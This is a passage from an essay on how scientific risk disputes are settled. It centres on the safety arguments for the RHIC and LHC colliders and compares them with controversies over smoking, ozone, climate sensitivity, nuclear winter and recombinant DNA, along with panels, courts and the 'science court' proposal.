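Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The figure has become a well-known precedent, even for proposed calculations about AI, but it could not have been derived from the 1946 report. When Kent asked Hans Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physicists had shown that the reactions they knew about could not spread, but they had not estimated the chance that they had missed something. The later dispute over particle colliders centred on the same omission.

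### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the alarm to a letter in *Scientific American* from a reader, Walter Wagner, who raised the fear that the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible, though he saw a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of creating strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the news media took up the story, and Brookhaven's director soon asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

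Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists think that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet would be a tiny lump of this strange matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, convert them into strange matter and grow. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe the possible end result as a ball with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

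In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's four reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, listed four conditions for strange matter to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, the collisions would have to be able to make them, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely, partly because the collisions are so hot. A strangelet should fall apart at some tens of billions of degrees, and RHIC's collisions reach more than a trillion. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares making a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace.

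Black holes became the main worry when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole because gravity between two particles is far too weak. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space too small to notice, gravity becomes strong at very short distances. Theorists calculated that the LHC might then make up to one microscopic black hole per second. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used in 1999 to rule out black holes.

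Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to vanish almost instantly. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation and shrink, and one this small should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But no one has observed this radiation directly, and a few physicists had questioned whether it always occurs. CERN's 2003 safety study had relied on this radiation. In 2008 Ellis and colleagues, most of them CERN physicists, wrote a new study that also covered what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

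### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that fly through space at nearly the speed of light. They have been hitting the Earth since it formed, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. The argument is that if such collisions could make something that destroys planets, they should have done so long ago.

The comparison has to allow for the way particles collide. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forwards. The energy available for making new particles is about √(2*Em*), where *E* is the energy of the cosmic ray and *m* is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass. The LHC's design energy is 14 TeV, or trillion electronvolts, comparable to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. A cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV to match it:

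√(2 × 100,000 × 0.00094) ≈ 14 TeV.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have hit the Earth. They expected the LHC's two main detectors to see a combined total of about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions over their planned lifetimes. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

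This argument hardly depends on any theory of black holes or strangelets, but it has a gap. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so their momentum largely cancels and the debris may move slowly. Debris from a cosmic ray collision keeps moving forwards, and a black hole made in one would travel at nearly the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it would pass through the Earth's atoms, which are mostly empty space, and leave in less than a tenth of a second. A black hole from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that a slow, neutral black hole would be harmless.

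Dar and colleagues had found a similar gap for strangelets in 1999. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, but a slow one might survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space, which produce slow debris. Any strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would destroy in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had increased the number of supernovae by half. From this, they calculated that fewer than one collision in 10¹⁹ could make a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC was at most 2 in a billion per year.

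Jaffe and colleagues instead used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface without turning it into strange matter. To apply this to RHIC, they had to assume that iron behaves much like gold and that some of the strangelets would have been slow enough to survive. Both calculations have loopholes. For example, a strangelet that decayed within a second would never reach a star, but it might last long enough to do harm on Earth.

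### White dwarfs and neutron stars

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) closed the gap for black holes by looking for objects dense enough to stop fast-moving ones. Its argument covers each possibility in turn. In the table, the "range of strong gravity" is the distance within which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than normal.

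| If a microscopic black hole were | What would happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, as theory predicts | It would vanish almost at once | Several different derivations of Hawking's result |
| Stable and electrically charged | Cosmic-ray black holes would stop inside the Earth, or inside the Sun if heavier than about 7 TeV | The Earth and the Sun still exist |
| Stable and neutral, with a range of strong gravity below 20 nanometres | It would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies | Calculations of its growth |
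| Stable and neutral, with a range of strong gravity above 1.5 nanometres | Cosmic-ray black holes would quickly destroy white dwarfs | White dwarfs more than a billion years old still exist |

The last two cases overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every possible range. Both are needed because some growth times are uncomfortably short. If there is only one extra dimension, a black hole could consume the Earth in as little as about 300,000 years.

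A white dwarf is the remnant of a star like the Sun, with roughly the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth. Neutron stars are far denser, but their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions may be weaker than the LHC's. Giddings and Mangano therefore used neutron stars mainly as supporting evidence. For instance, cosmic rays could hit an ordinary companion star and send black holes into the neutron star. Some white dwarfs also have strong magnetic fields, and according to Johnson, the argument rests on eight that have a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

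Whenever Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a number, they chose the value least favourable to their conclusion. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. They also assumed that most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, although the evidence favoured protons. A heavy nucleus shares its energy among many particles, so this reduces the number of black holes that cosmic rays could have made. They still concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

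Johnson complains that CERN's official review, by Ellis and colleagues, made the case sound simpler than it was. Ellis and colleagues wrote that nature had already run such experiments on Earth through cosmic-ray collisions and "the planet still exists", although Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not stop every kind of black hole. The complaint is only partly fair, since Ellis and colleagues explain a few pages later the difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and those made by a collider.

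In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders*, Plaga (2008) tried to find a case the argument had missed. In Plaga's scenario, a black hole radiates so weakly at first that it grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. Every second after that, it releases as much energy as a 12-megaton bomb. The same black hole inside a white dwarf would increase the star's brightness by only about a ten-thousandth, so astronomers would not notice it.

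Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had misused the formula for the power of Hawking radiation. That power depends on a black hole's radius, and larger black holes radiate less. Plaga had calculated the power from the mass, using a relation between mass and radius that holds only for ordinary gravity. Under that relation, a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁵ centimetres, but the one in Plaga's scenario had a radius of about 10⁻⁵ centimetres. With the larger radius, the power falls by a factor of about 10²³, to a tenth of a microwatt.

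This seems to rule out the explosion, although Plaga defended the scenario in a later version of the paper. Plaga also argued that the lightest black holes might pass through white dwarfs without stopping. This objection is harder to dismiss, because Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes heavy enough for existing theory to describe reliably, and no one knows how lighter ones would behave. But a black hole that interacted too weakly to stop inside a white dwarf would probably also take a long time to start growing inside the Earth.

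### How small does the risk have to be?

Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this was wrong. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

Over the planned ten years of operation, the upper limit on the risk of catastrophe was 2 in 100 million. With about 6 billion people in the world, that limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers had said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such statements, the reviewers removed them and said instead that they would not try to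 decide what risk was acceptable. By then the US government had authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the original version.

To find a better standard, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which call for further precautions unless the risk of an accident that might kill about five people is below one in a million per year. A consistent rule for an accident that kills everyone would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the limit to about 10⁻²².

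Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But expected deaths are a standard measure of risk, and his group had offered the limit as reassurance. The figure of 120 deaths is the upper limit allowed by the supernova evidence, not a forecast, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. Kent's criticism shows that this evidence was not enough by itself, so the case for RHIC also had to rest on the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

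### Survival as evidence

Arguments from the Earth's survival have another weakness. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that no one could observe that their own planet had been destroyed. Suppose natural collisions destroy half of all inhabited planets every billion years. After four billion years, one in sixteen is left, and the people on the surviving planets look back on four billion years of safety. They would see the same record if the collisions were harmless, so they cannot tell from the record alone whether collisions are dangerous.

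One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left someone alive to notice. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and many stars have survived for about ten billion years. Giddings and Mangano later used white dwarfs, which also avoid the problem.

The remedy does not work for vacuum decay, a third feared disaster, in which a collision changes empty space into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it before it arrived. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because about 10⁴⁷ similar collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us, but their argument relies on our own survival as evidence.

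Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, long after many other habitable planets. If disasters strike at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region of space survives for *t* years is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ were small, most regions would have been destroyed before the Earth formed, and nearly all observers would live on planets older than ours. From estimates of when planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They also took from the Brookhaven report that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than colliders to trigger a disaster. This gave an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the chance of a collider disaster.

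Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the method fails for most disasters. An asteroid or a strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet that forms late is no less likely to survive. This is correct, but it weakens the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper less, because that version relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not it already had planets. Kent also noted that, on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only ten times more likely to cause a disaster than collisions in the collider, so the limit on the collider's risk would be 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

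### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these limits assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens when we allow for mistakes. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is

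10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. A smaller calculated risk would therefore hardly help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. On the same assumptions about flaws, even that figure would leave an overall risk of one in a million.

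A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3%. And RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem with survival as evidence.

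A calculation can be wrong because of an error in the basic theory, the model of the particular situation or the arithmetic. Physicists at Los Alamos, who had been right about the atmosphere, made a modelling mistake in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

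The formula is beyond dispute, but its result depends heavily on the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues used one in a thousand as an illustration and admitted that no one knows the figure. If it were one in a billion, the overall risk would also be about one in a billion. A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but does not make the danger real. Jaffe and colleagues had made this point about the loopholes in the cosmic-ray limits, writing that even if valid, these "would not make dangerous strangelet production at RHIC more likely". All four of their unlikely conditions for disaster would still have to hold.

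For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a risk that people might accept. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, then the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this was too bold to assume without a substantial argument, which no one had provided.

The physicists' best answer is that their case rests on several arguments. If three independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. If the risk of disaster in that case is still one in a thousand, possible flaws add about one in a trillion to the calculated risk, instead of one in a million, so the overall risk stays close to the calculated one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept this reasoning and praise Giddings and Mangano for using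 several arguments, but they still want more analysis.

As with the evidence on climate sensitivity, the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, and Kent had warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC shared some assumptions. For black holes, one shared assumption makes a disaster less likely. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the principles behind both, a stable black hole would probably keep its charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped in the Earth or the Sun. A disaster would therefore require black holes to lose their charge without emitting Hawking radiation. The white-dwarf argument would still apply in that case, because it depends on neither process and uses the behaviour of gravity and dense matter over distances where physicists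 have tested both well.

These arguments may still share errors, since the same few people developed and checked them. In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero wrote that most colleagues who discussed RHIC seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes assigning one group to find flaws in the safety case, and Ord and colleagues later made a similar suggestion. Plaga and Kent did some of this work as outside critics, but no one had appointed them.

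### What the courts decided

Opponents of the LHC went to court in the United States and Europe to stop it. Wagner, whose letter had started the argument over RHIC, sued in Hawaii with Luis Sancho. In 2008 a federal judge dismissed the case because the court had no jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that Wagner could not sue over a speculative fear of future harm. That year Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also turned away a complaint, because the woman who brought it had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. CERN was hard to sue in Switzerland and France, its host countries, because it has legal immunity there.

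None of these courts held a trial on the physics, so their decisions are not evidence that the collider was safe. A judge who did hear such a case would struggle to find a neutral expert because, as Johnson points out, any physicist who testified might fear for their career or, if the critics were right, for the planet. Johnson suggests that judges could instead examine how scientists had reached their conclusion, including whether the theory was unstable, whether earlier safety work contained errors and whether the reviewers had reasons to be biased. Such a review could expose carelessness in a safety assessment, but it could not establish that the assessment was correct.

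### What years of operation add

The LHC made its first collisions in 2009 and ran, with long breaks, until CERN switched it off in June 2026 for a major upgrade. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Seventeen years without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 16% per year. As Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, survivors would also see a safe record however high the risk had been. And if a black hole needs at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, the Earth would still be here even if the LHC had made one.

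The Large Hadron Collider's years of safe operation are evidence against the disasters that would happen fastest. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, had calculated that black holes from the collider might destroy the Earth in a little over five years. The collider first ran close to its full energy in 2015, and that much time has since passed.

Measurements from the colliders are more useful evidence than their years of safe operation. RHIC's detectors showed that its collisions produce different particles in almost exactly the proportions expected from a very hot furnace, where strangelets are unlikely to form. Collisions of copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron nuclei, showed the same pattern. The speeds of the particles supported what Jaffe and colleagues had assumed in their argument based on the Moon. At the LHC, physicists searched for the bursts of particles that evaporating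 black holes would produce and found none. A stable black hole would leave a different trace, but the result makes it less likely that the LHC can create black holes of any kind.

CERN plans to restart the LHC in 2030 with a collision rate up to ten times that of the original design. The collider has run safely so far, but with fewer collisions than the upgrade is meant to produce, so its record cannot show that the larger number will be safe. The comparison with cosmic rays is easier to extend, because even if the upgraded LHC makes ten times as many collisions as Ellis and colleagues assumed, cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 10,000 such programmes.

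## Which kinds of evidence and institutions ended these disputes?

Collisions like those in a particle collider have been happening in nature for billions of years, so physicists could check whether they had done any damage. Researchers in the other five disputes needed other kinds of evidence. The table's durations are rough and run from the first large studies or public warnings to the time when most specialists agreed.

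| | Smoking | Ozone depletion | Climate sensitivity | Nuclear winter | Recombinant DNA | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could researchers count the harm? | Yes, in deaths | Yes, once ozone fell | Partly: they can measure the warming so far | No | No, none appeared | No |
| Was there a natural analogue? | Not needed | Weak: a solar outburst in 1972 | Yes: ancient climates | Partial: wildfire smoke | Partial: ordinary K-12 and a mouse virus | Yes: cosmic rays |
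| Could they test the hazard safely? | Only in animals | Yes, one reaction at a time | No | Only in parts | Yes, in sealed laboratories | No |
| Did rival explanations predict different observations? | Yes | Yes | Partly: several values fit the same data | Yes, but no one has made the key measurements | Yes | Yes, for old stars |
| Who had a stake? | Tobacco companies, doctors who smoked | Makers of CFCs | Energy companies, governments | Weapons laboratories, disarmament campaigners | Biologists, universities, drug companies | The laboratories and their physicists |
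| What ended it? | Cohort studies and the failure of other explanations | Measurements over Antarctica | Nothing yet, though combined evidence narrowed the range | Nothing yet | Judgement about K-12, a safe record, and outside interests | Calculations checked against stars, then the decision to run |
| How long did it take? | About 8 years (1950–58) | About 14 years (1974–88) | Still open; 42 years to narrow the official range | Still open after more than 40 years | About 8 years (1973–81) | About 9 years (1999–2008), though most physicists never shared the fear |
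| Did action come before agreement? | No | Yes | Yes, in part | No clear case of action | Yes | No restriction; reviews came before the LHC started |

### Conditions for closure

The clearest difference between the disputes that ended and those still open is that, in the ones that ended, rival explanations predicted different observations and researchers then made those observations. Flights over Antarctica tested chlorine against other explanations for ozone loss, and long cohort studies tested Berkson's objections to the evidence on smoking.

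In the dispute over nuclear winter, there are no measurements to check the predictions against. Specialists can sometimes agree without a decisive observation, as they did at Falmouth about E. coli K-12, nearly two years before the mouse results appeared. Their long experience with the strain apparently took the place of such an observation, but specialists rarely have that much experience with a new technology.

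Measuring the harm was not always necessary or sufficient to settle a dispute. It was essential for smoking, but NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA when there were no illnesses to count. Thermometers have recorded global warming for more than a century, but climate sensitivity is still uncertain.

Natural analogues also have a mixed record. Cosmic rays helped to end the collider dispute, but wildfire smoke has not ended the one over nuclear winter, because it is a poor guide to how much soot a burning city would produce. An analogue helps to end a dispute only if it resembles the feared event on the point in dispute.

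Powerful interests do not explain which disputes stay open. Specialists agreed about smoking within about eight years, even though the tobacco companies had a great deal to lose. The dispute over nuclear winter threatens no consumer industry and is still open after forty years.

The two open disputes are both about amounts. The argument over nuclear winter is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, though it looks like a yes-or-no question. The ozone dispute also began with an amount, and forecasts of the eventual loss were still changing in 1985. Chemists ended it by establishing what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica, which was a narrower question. Narrowing a question can leave other important questions unanswered, as critics of the recombinant DNA rules complained.

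People could act before they agreed, and acting early may have helped them reach agreement. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examined how the United States handled five technological risks, including recombinant DNA and ozone loss. It found that officials often took precautions first and then used tests to reduce the uncertainty, without waiting for people to be hurt. The biologists' pause and the 1976 rules fit this pattern. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some harm, such as cancers from chemicals, might not yet have appeared.

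### Why more research can widen a dispute

The sociologist Harry Collins has followed the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory, since 1972. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. This did not settle the matter, because the other detectors might have been faulty. The obvious way to check a detector is to see whether it finds the waves, but no one knew whether there were any to find. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. People will trust the experiments that match what they already believe about an effect, so repeating the experiment can give both sides more to argue with.

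Ozone scientists also distrusted accurate readings from Antarctica at first because the readings were so low. Their doubts ended when a satellite and ground instruments, which were very unlikely to share a fault, showed the same ozone loss.

*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the philosopher Allan Franklin's reply to Collins, which is that physicists can calibrate an instrument by feeding it a known signal and seeing whether it responds. This tests the instrument without assuming anything about the disputed effect. The researchers who tested polyoma, the mouse virus, did much the same when they injected its DNA by itself to show that they could detect an infection.

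Calibration is a good but incomplete answer, because a critic can say that the known signal differs from the real one. Weber accepted a calibration that used electrical forces, and Collins remarks on a Cardiff University web page that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting it. Critics could likewise object that the polyoma experiments tested for infection, not cancer. But each such objection needs a reason, and critics can run out of reasons. According to Nautilus, physicists agreed by 1975 that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

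In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) says only that data cannot decide a question in the short term if some scientists are still willing to argue, a more modest claim than he made in the 1970s. When much larger detectors recorded a gravitational-wave signal in September 2015, Collins was convinced within three days. The experimenter's regress therefore explains why disputes last better than it explains how they end. It is most serious where calibration is impossible, as with simulations of burning cities.

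Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that research can widen a dispute even if every result is sound. A problem such as climate change involves far more facts than anyone can combine into one account, so everyone has to choose among them. People with different values will choose different facts, and can do so honestly. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research gives each side more sound facts to support its position.

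Scientific training also affects the selection. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, judged the paper by the standards of a genetics laboratory and called it worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plants, agreed that half of it was weak but thought the other half was well supported and important. Sarewitz concludes that much of what people call uncertainty is a failure of different kinds of knowledge to fit together, and that it grows as more disciplines and interests join a dispute.

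His best numerical example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. For more than a decade, studies estimated that water flowed through the rock at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, low enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the Department of Energy then dug a tunnel. Scientists found traces of nuclear weapons tests in water 300 metres down, so the water had got there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to measure the traces again gave inconsistent results.

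This example supports Sarewitz's description better than his title. The range widened, but the earlier agreement was probably wrong and came from laboratories working for the agency that wanted to build the site. A government is better off learning that it has been overconfident, even if the dispute becomes more heated.

Climate sensitivity, another of Sarewitz's examples, has since become evidence against his argument. In 2004 the official range had not changed for 25 years, and some studies gave much wider ones. The political stakes then rose further and scientists from even more fields joined in, yet in 2020 a group of 25 scientists narrowed the range by combining several lines of evidence. This worked because every line could be used to estimate the same number. The maize scientists had no common number to estimate, so their different training kept them in disagreement. Sarewitz's argument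 seems strongest for broad questions, such as whether a technology is good for the environment.

Sarewitz treats ozone as an apparent exception. He points out that the problem had a single main cause, that diplomats favoured limits before the science was settled, and that DuPont had substitutes. These points explain the treaty well, but not why scientists abandoned the rival theories of the ozone hole.

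Sarewitz proposes a "quiet period" for scientific debate when a controversy is stuck, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum would also have to state their values and interests. His model is the US presidential election of 2000, in which the official margin in Florida was 537 votes and more than 175,000 ballots were in doubt. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days without finding out who had really won. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, object that the proposal restores the separation of facts from values that Sarewitz had shown to be unrealistic. The election is also a poor model for long-lasting harms, because voters can correct a mistake four years later, while CFCs released during a quiet period would destroy ozone for decades.

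### What panels, regulators and courts did

Appointed panels were most useful when the evidence already existed but people distrusted those who had collected it. The Surgeon General's committee, whose members the tobacco industry could have vetoed, is the clearest example. The National Academies' committee on nuclear winter was also careful and independent, but no one had made the measurements it needed. The weakness of Brookhaven's review was that physicists were reviewing a physics experiment.

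Panels that report repeatedly can keep policy up to date, as the review panels under the Montreal Protocol did. But they can also become attached to an old answer, as the IPCC probably did with its range for climate sensitivity.

NIH had an unusually easy task for a regulator. The historian David Collingridge explained why the risks of a technology are usually hard to control. Early on, no one knows enough about the harm to choose the right rules, and later, too many people depend on the technology to accept them. Millions of people, for example, smoked cigarettes before anyone had counted the deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that governments manage risks better when the danger comes from research itself and not from products already in wide use. Recombinant DNA fits this well. Most of the work took place in laboratories that depended on NIH's money, so the agency could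 impose rules early and change them as evidence came in. But NIH was also promoting the research it regulated, so critics had reason to ask whether it relaxed the rules too quickly.

Courts did little to settle any of the six scientific questions. Their main contribution was to expose the tobacco companies' internal records, because courts can uncover concealment in ways that scientific panels cannot.

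### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for scientific disputes. Journalists later nicknamed it the *science court*. Experts on each side would state their factual claims and question each other in front of judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would report what was known but not recommend a policy.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who helped develop the plan, recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that a task force under President Ford worked out a procedure, and that about 250 people attended a meeting on it in 1976. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Days later Jimmy Carter became president. His administration had other priorities, and the full trial never took place.

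Mazur and Kantrowitz ran smaller versions at universities. In one, Mazur refereed between scientists who disagreed about whether the electric and magnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harm health. They had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement. Two scientists who thought the fields were harmful wrote a list of claims, and their opponents replied that the claims were too vague to test. The revised list was much clearer, and Mazur stopped there because he had shown that the two sides could isolate the facts in dispute.

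Mazur concluded from these trials that opposing experts disagree about less than they think, and that separating factual questions from policy is practical. The few remaining disagreements always arose from missing data. Judges could only have reported that no one knew the answer, so Mazur decided that the court did not need them, only a referee and two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts.

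This fits the nuclear winter dispute well, since a judge could not tell the two sides how much of a concrete city would burn. But identifying the missing data does not guarantee that anyone will collect them. Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. A voluntary science court would therefore have trouble getting both sides to attend. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) later suggested a version for the judicial system, which can require people to appear.

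### How assessments go wrong

Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied how assessment panels work in *Discerning Experts* (2019), through the cases of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In their Scientific American summary, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, they reported no fraud and little reason to doubt the panels' conclusions overall. But they found that panels tend to underestimate how severe a threat is and how soon it will arrive.

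One reason is the wish to speak with one voice. When members' estimates differ, everyone can agree only on the lower range. If nine experts expect a harm of 5 and a tenth expects 100, the average is 14.5, but the strongest statement all ten can sign is that the harm will be at least 5. Scientists also worry more about the embarrassment of a false alarm than about an underestimate, and some refuse to give any figure when the data conflict. All of this happened when the IPCC assessed the ice sheet for its 2007 report. Some members thought it might break up soon, others saw only a distant risk, and others would not give an estimate. The panel reported the distant risk, which everyone accepted.

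Panels can also lose expertise by trying to look impartial. The organisers of some ozone assessments did not invite Rowland, one of the two chemists who had discovered the threat, because he had spoken out on policy. The Surgeon General's committee also excluded people who had spoken out, which worked well because the studies were already published and outsiders could learn to read them. Excluding such people is riskier in a field where only a few people understand the problem.

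The book's explanation is convincing for the ice sheet, but scientists do not always underestimate risks. The 1984 forecast of ozone loss was too low mainly because some of the chemistry was missing, and no rule about consensus would have supplied it. Predictions of global warming as a whole have been broadly accurate since at least 1990, as the researcher Amber Kerr told Science Feedback. The scientists at Asilomar overestimated the danger from K-12.

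A panel on influenza made a more harmful mistake in the same direction. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen (not the climate scientist) and Tickner, describes how twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and one theory held that dangerous strains return every sixty or seventy years. An expert committee recommended vaccinating the whole country. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes the committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans were vaccinated and some of them died as a result.

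Like the ice sheet panel, the flu committee presented a public consensus that hid disagreement, but it erred in the opposite direction. Its members feared acting too late more than raising a false alarm. Consensus probably pushes a panel towards whichever mistake its members fear less. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues recommend that panels explain their disagreements instead of treating consensus as a goal, which would help in both situations.

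### How often are warnings right?

Six famous disputes are not a representative sample, because historians write about warnings that came true or caused a long fight, and many others left little record. With so few cases, a pattern can also easily appear by chance. If a feature applies to two of the six disputes at random, there is a 1 in 15 chance that they are the two still unsettled. Someone who checks ten unrelated features of this kind has about an even chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern exactly. The conditions for closure are therefore tentative, and the reasons behind them matter more than how closely they fit the table.

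Larger collections of cases give a better idea of how often warnings are right. Mazur used three decades of further knowledge to judge 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in the 1970s. According to a review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if few other health scares were in the news at the time, but the amount of publicity made no difference.

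These clues are useful but weak. In the summer of 1974, scientists at leading institutions published warnings about CFCs and recombinant DNA within weeks of each other. The two warnings would have scored about equally on Mazur's test, but CFCs did deplete the ozone layer, while the feared epidemic of altered E. coli K-12 never happened. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT would have scored badly, because she was writing as a journalist when other scares were in the news.

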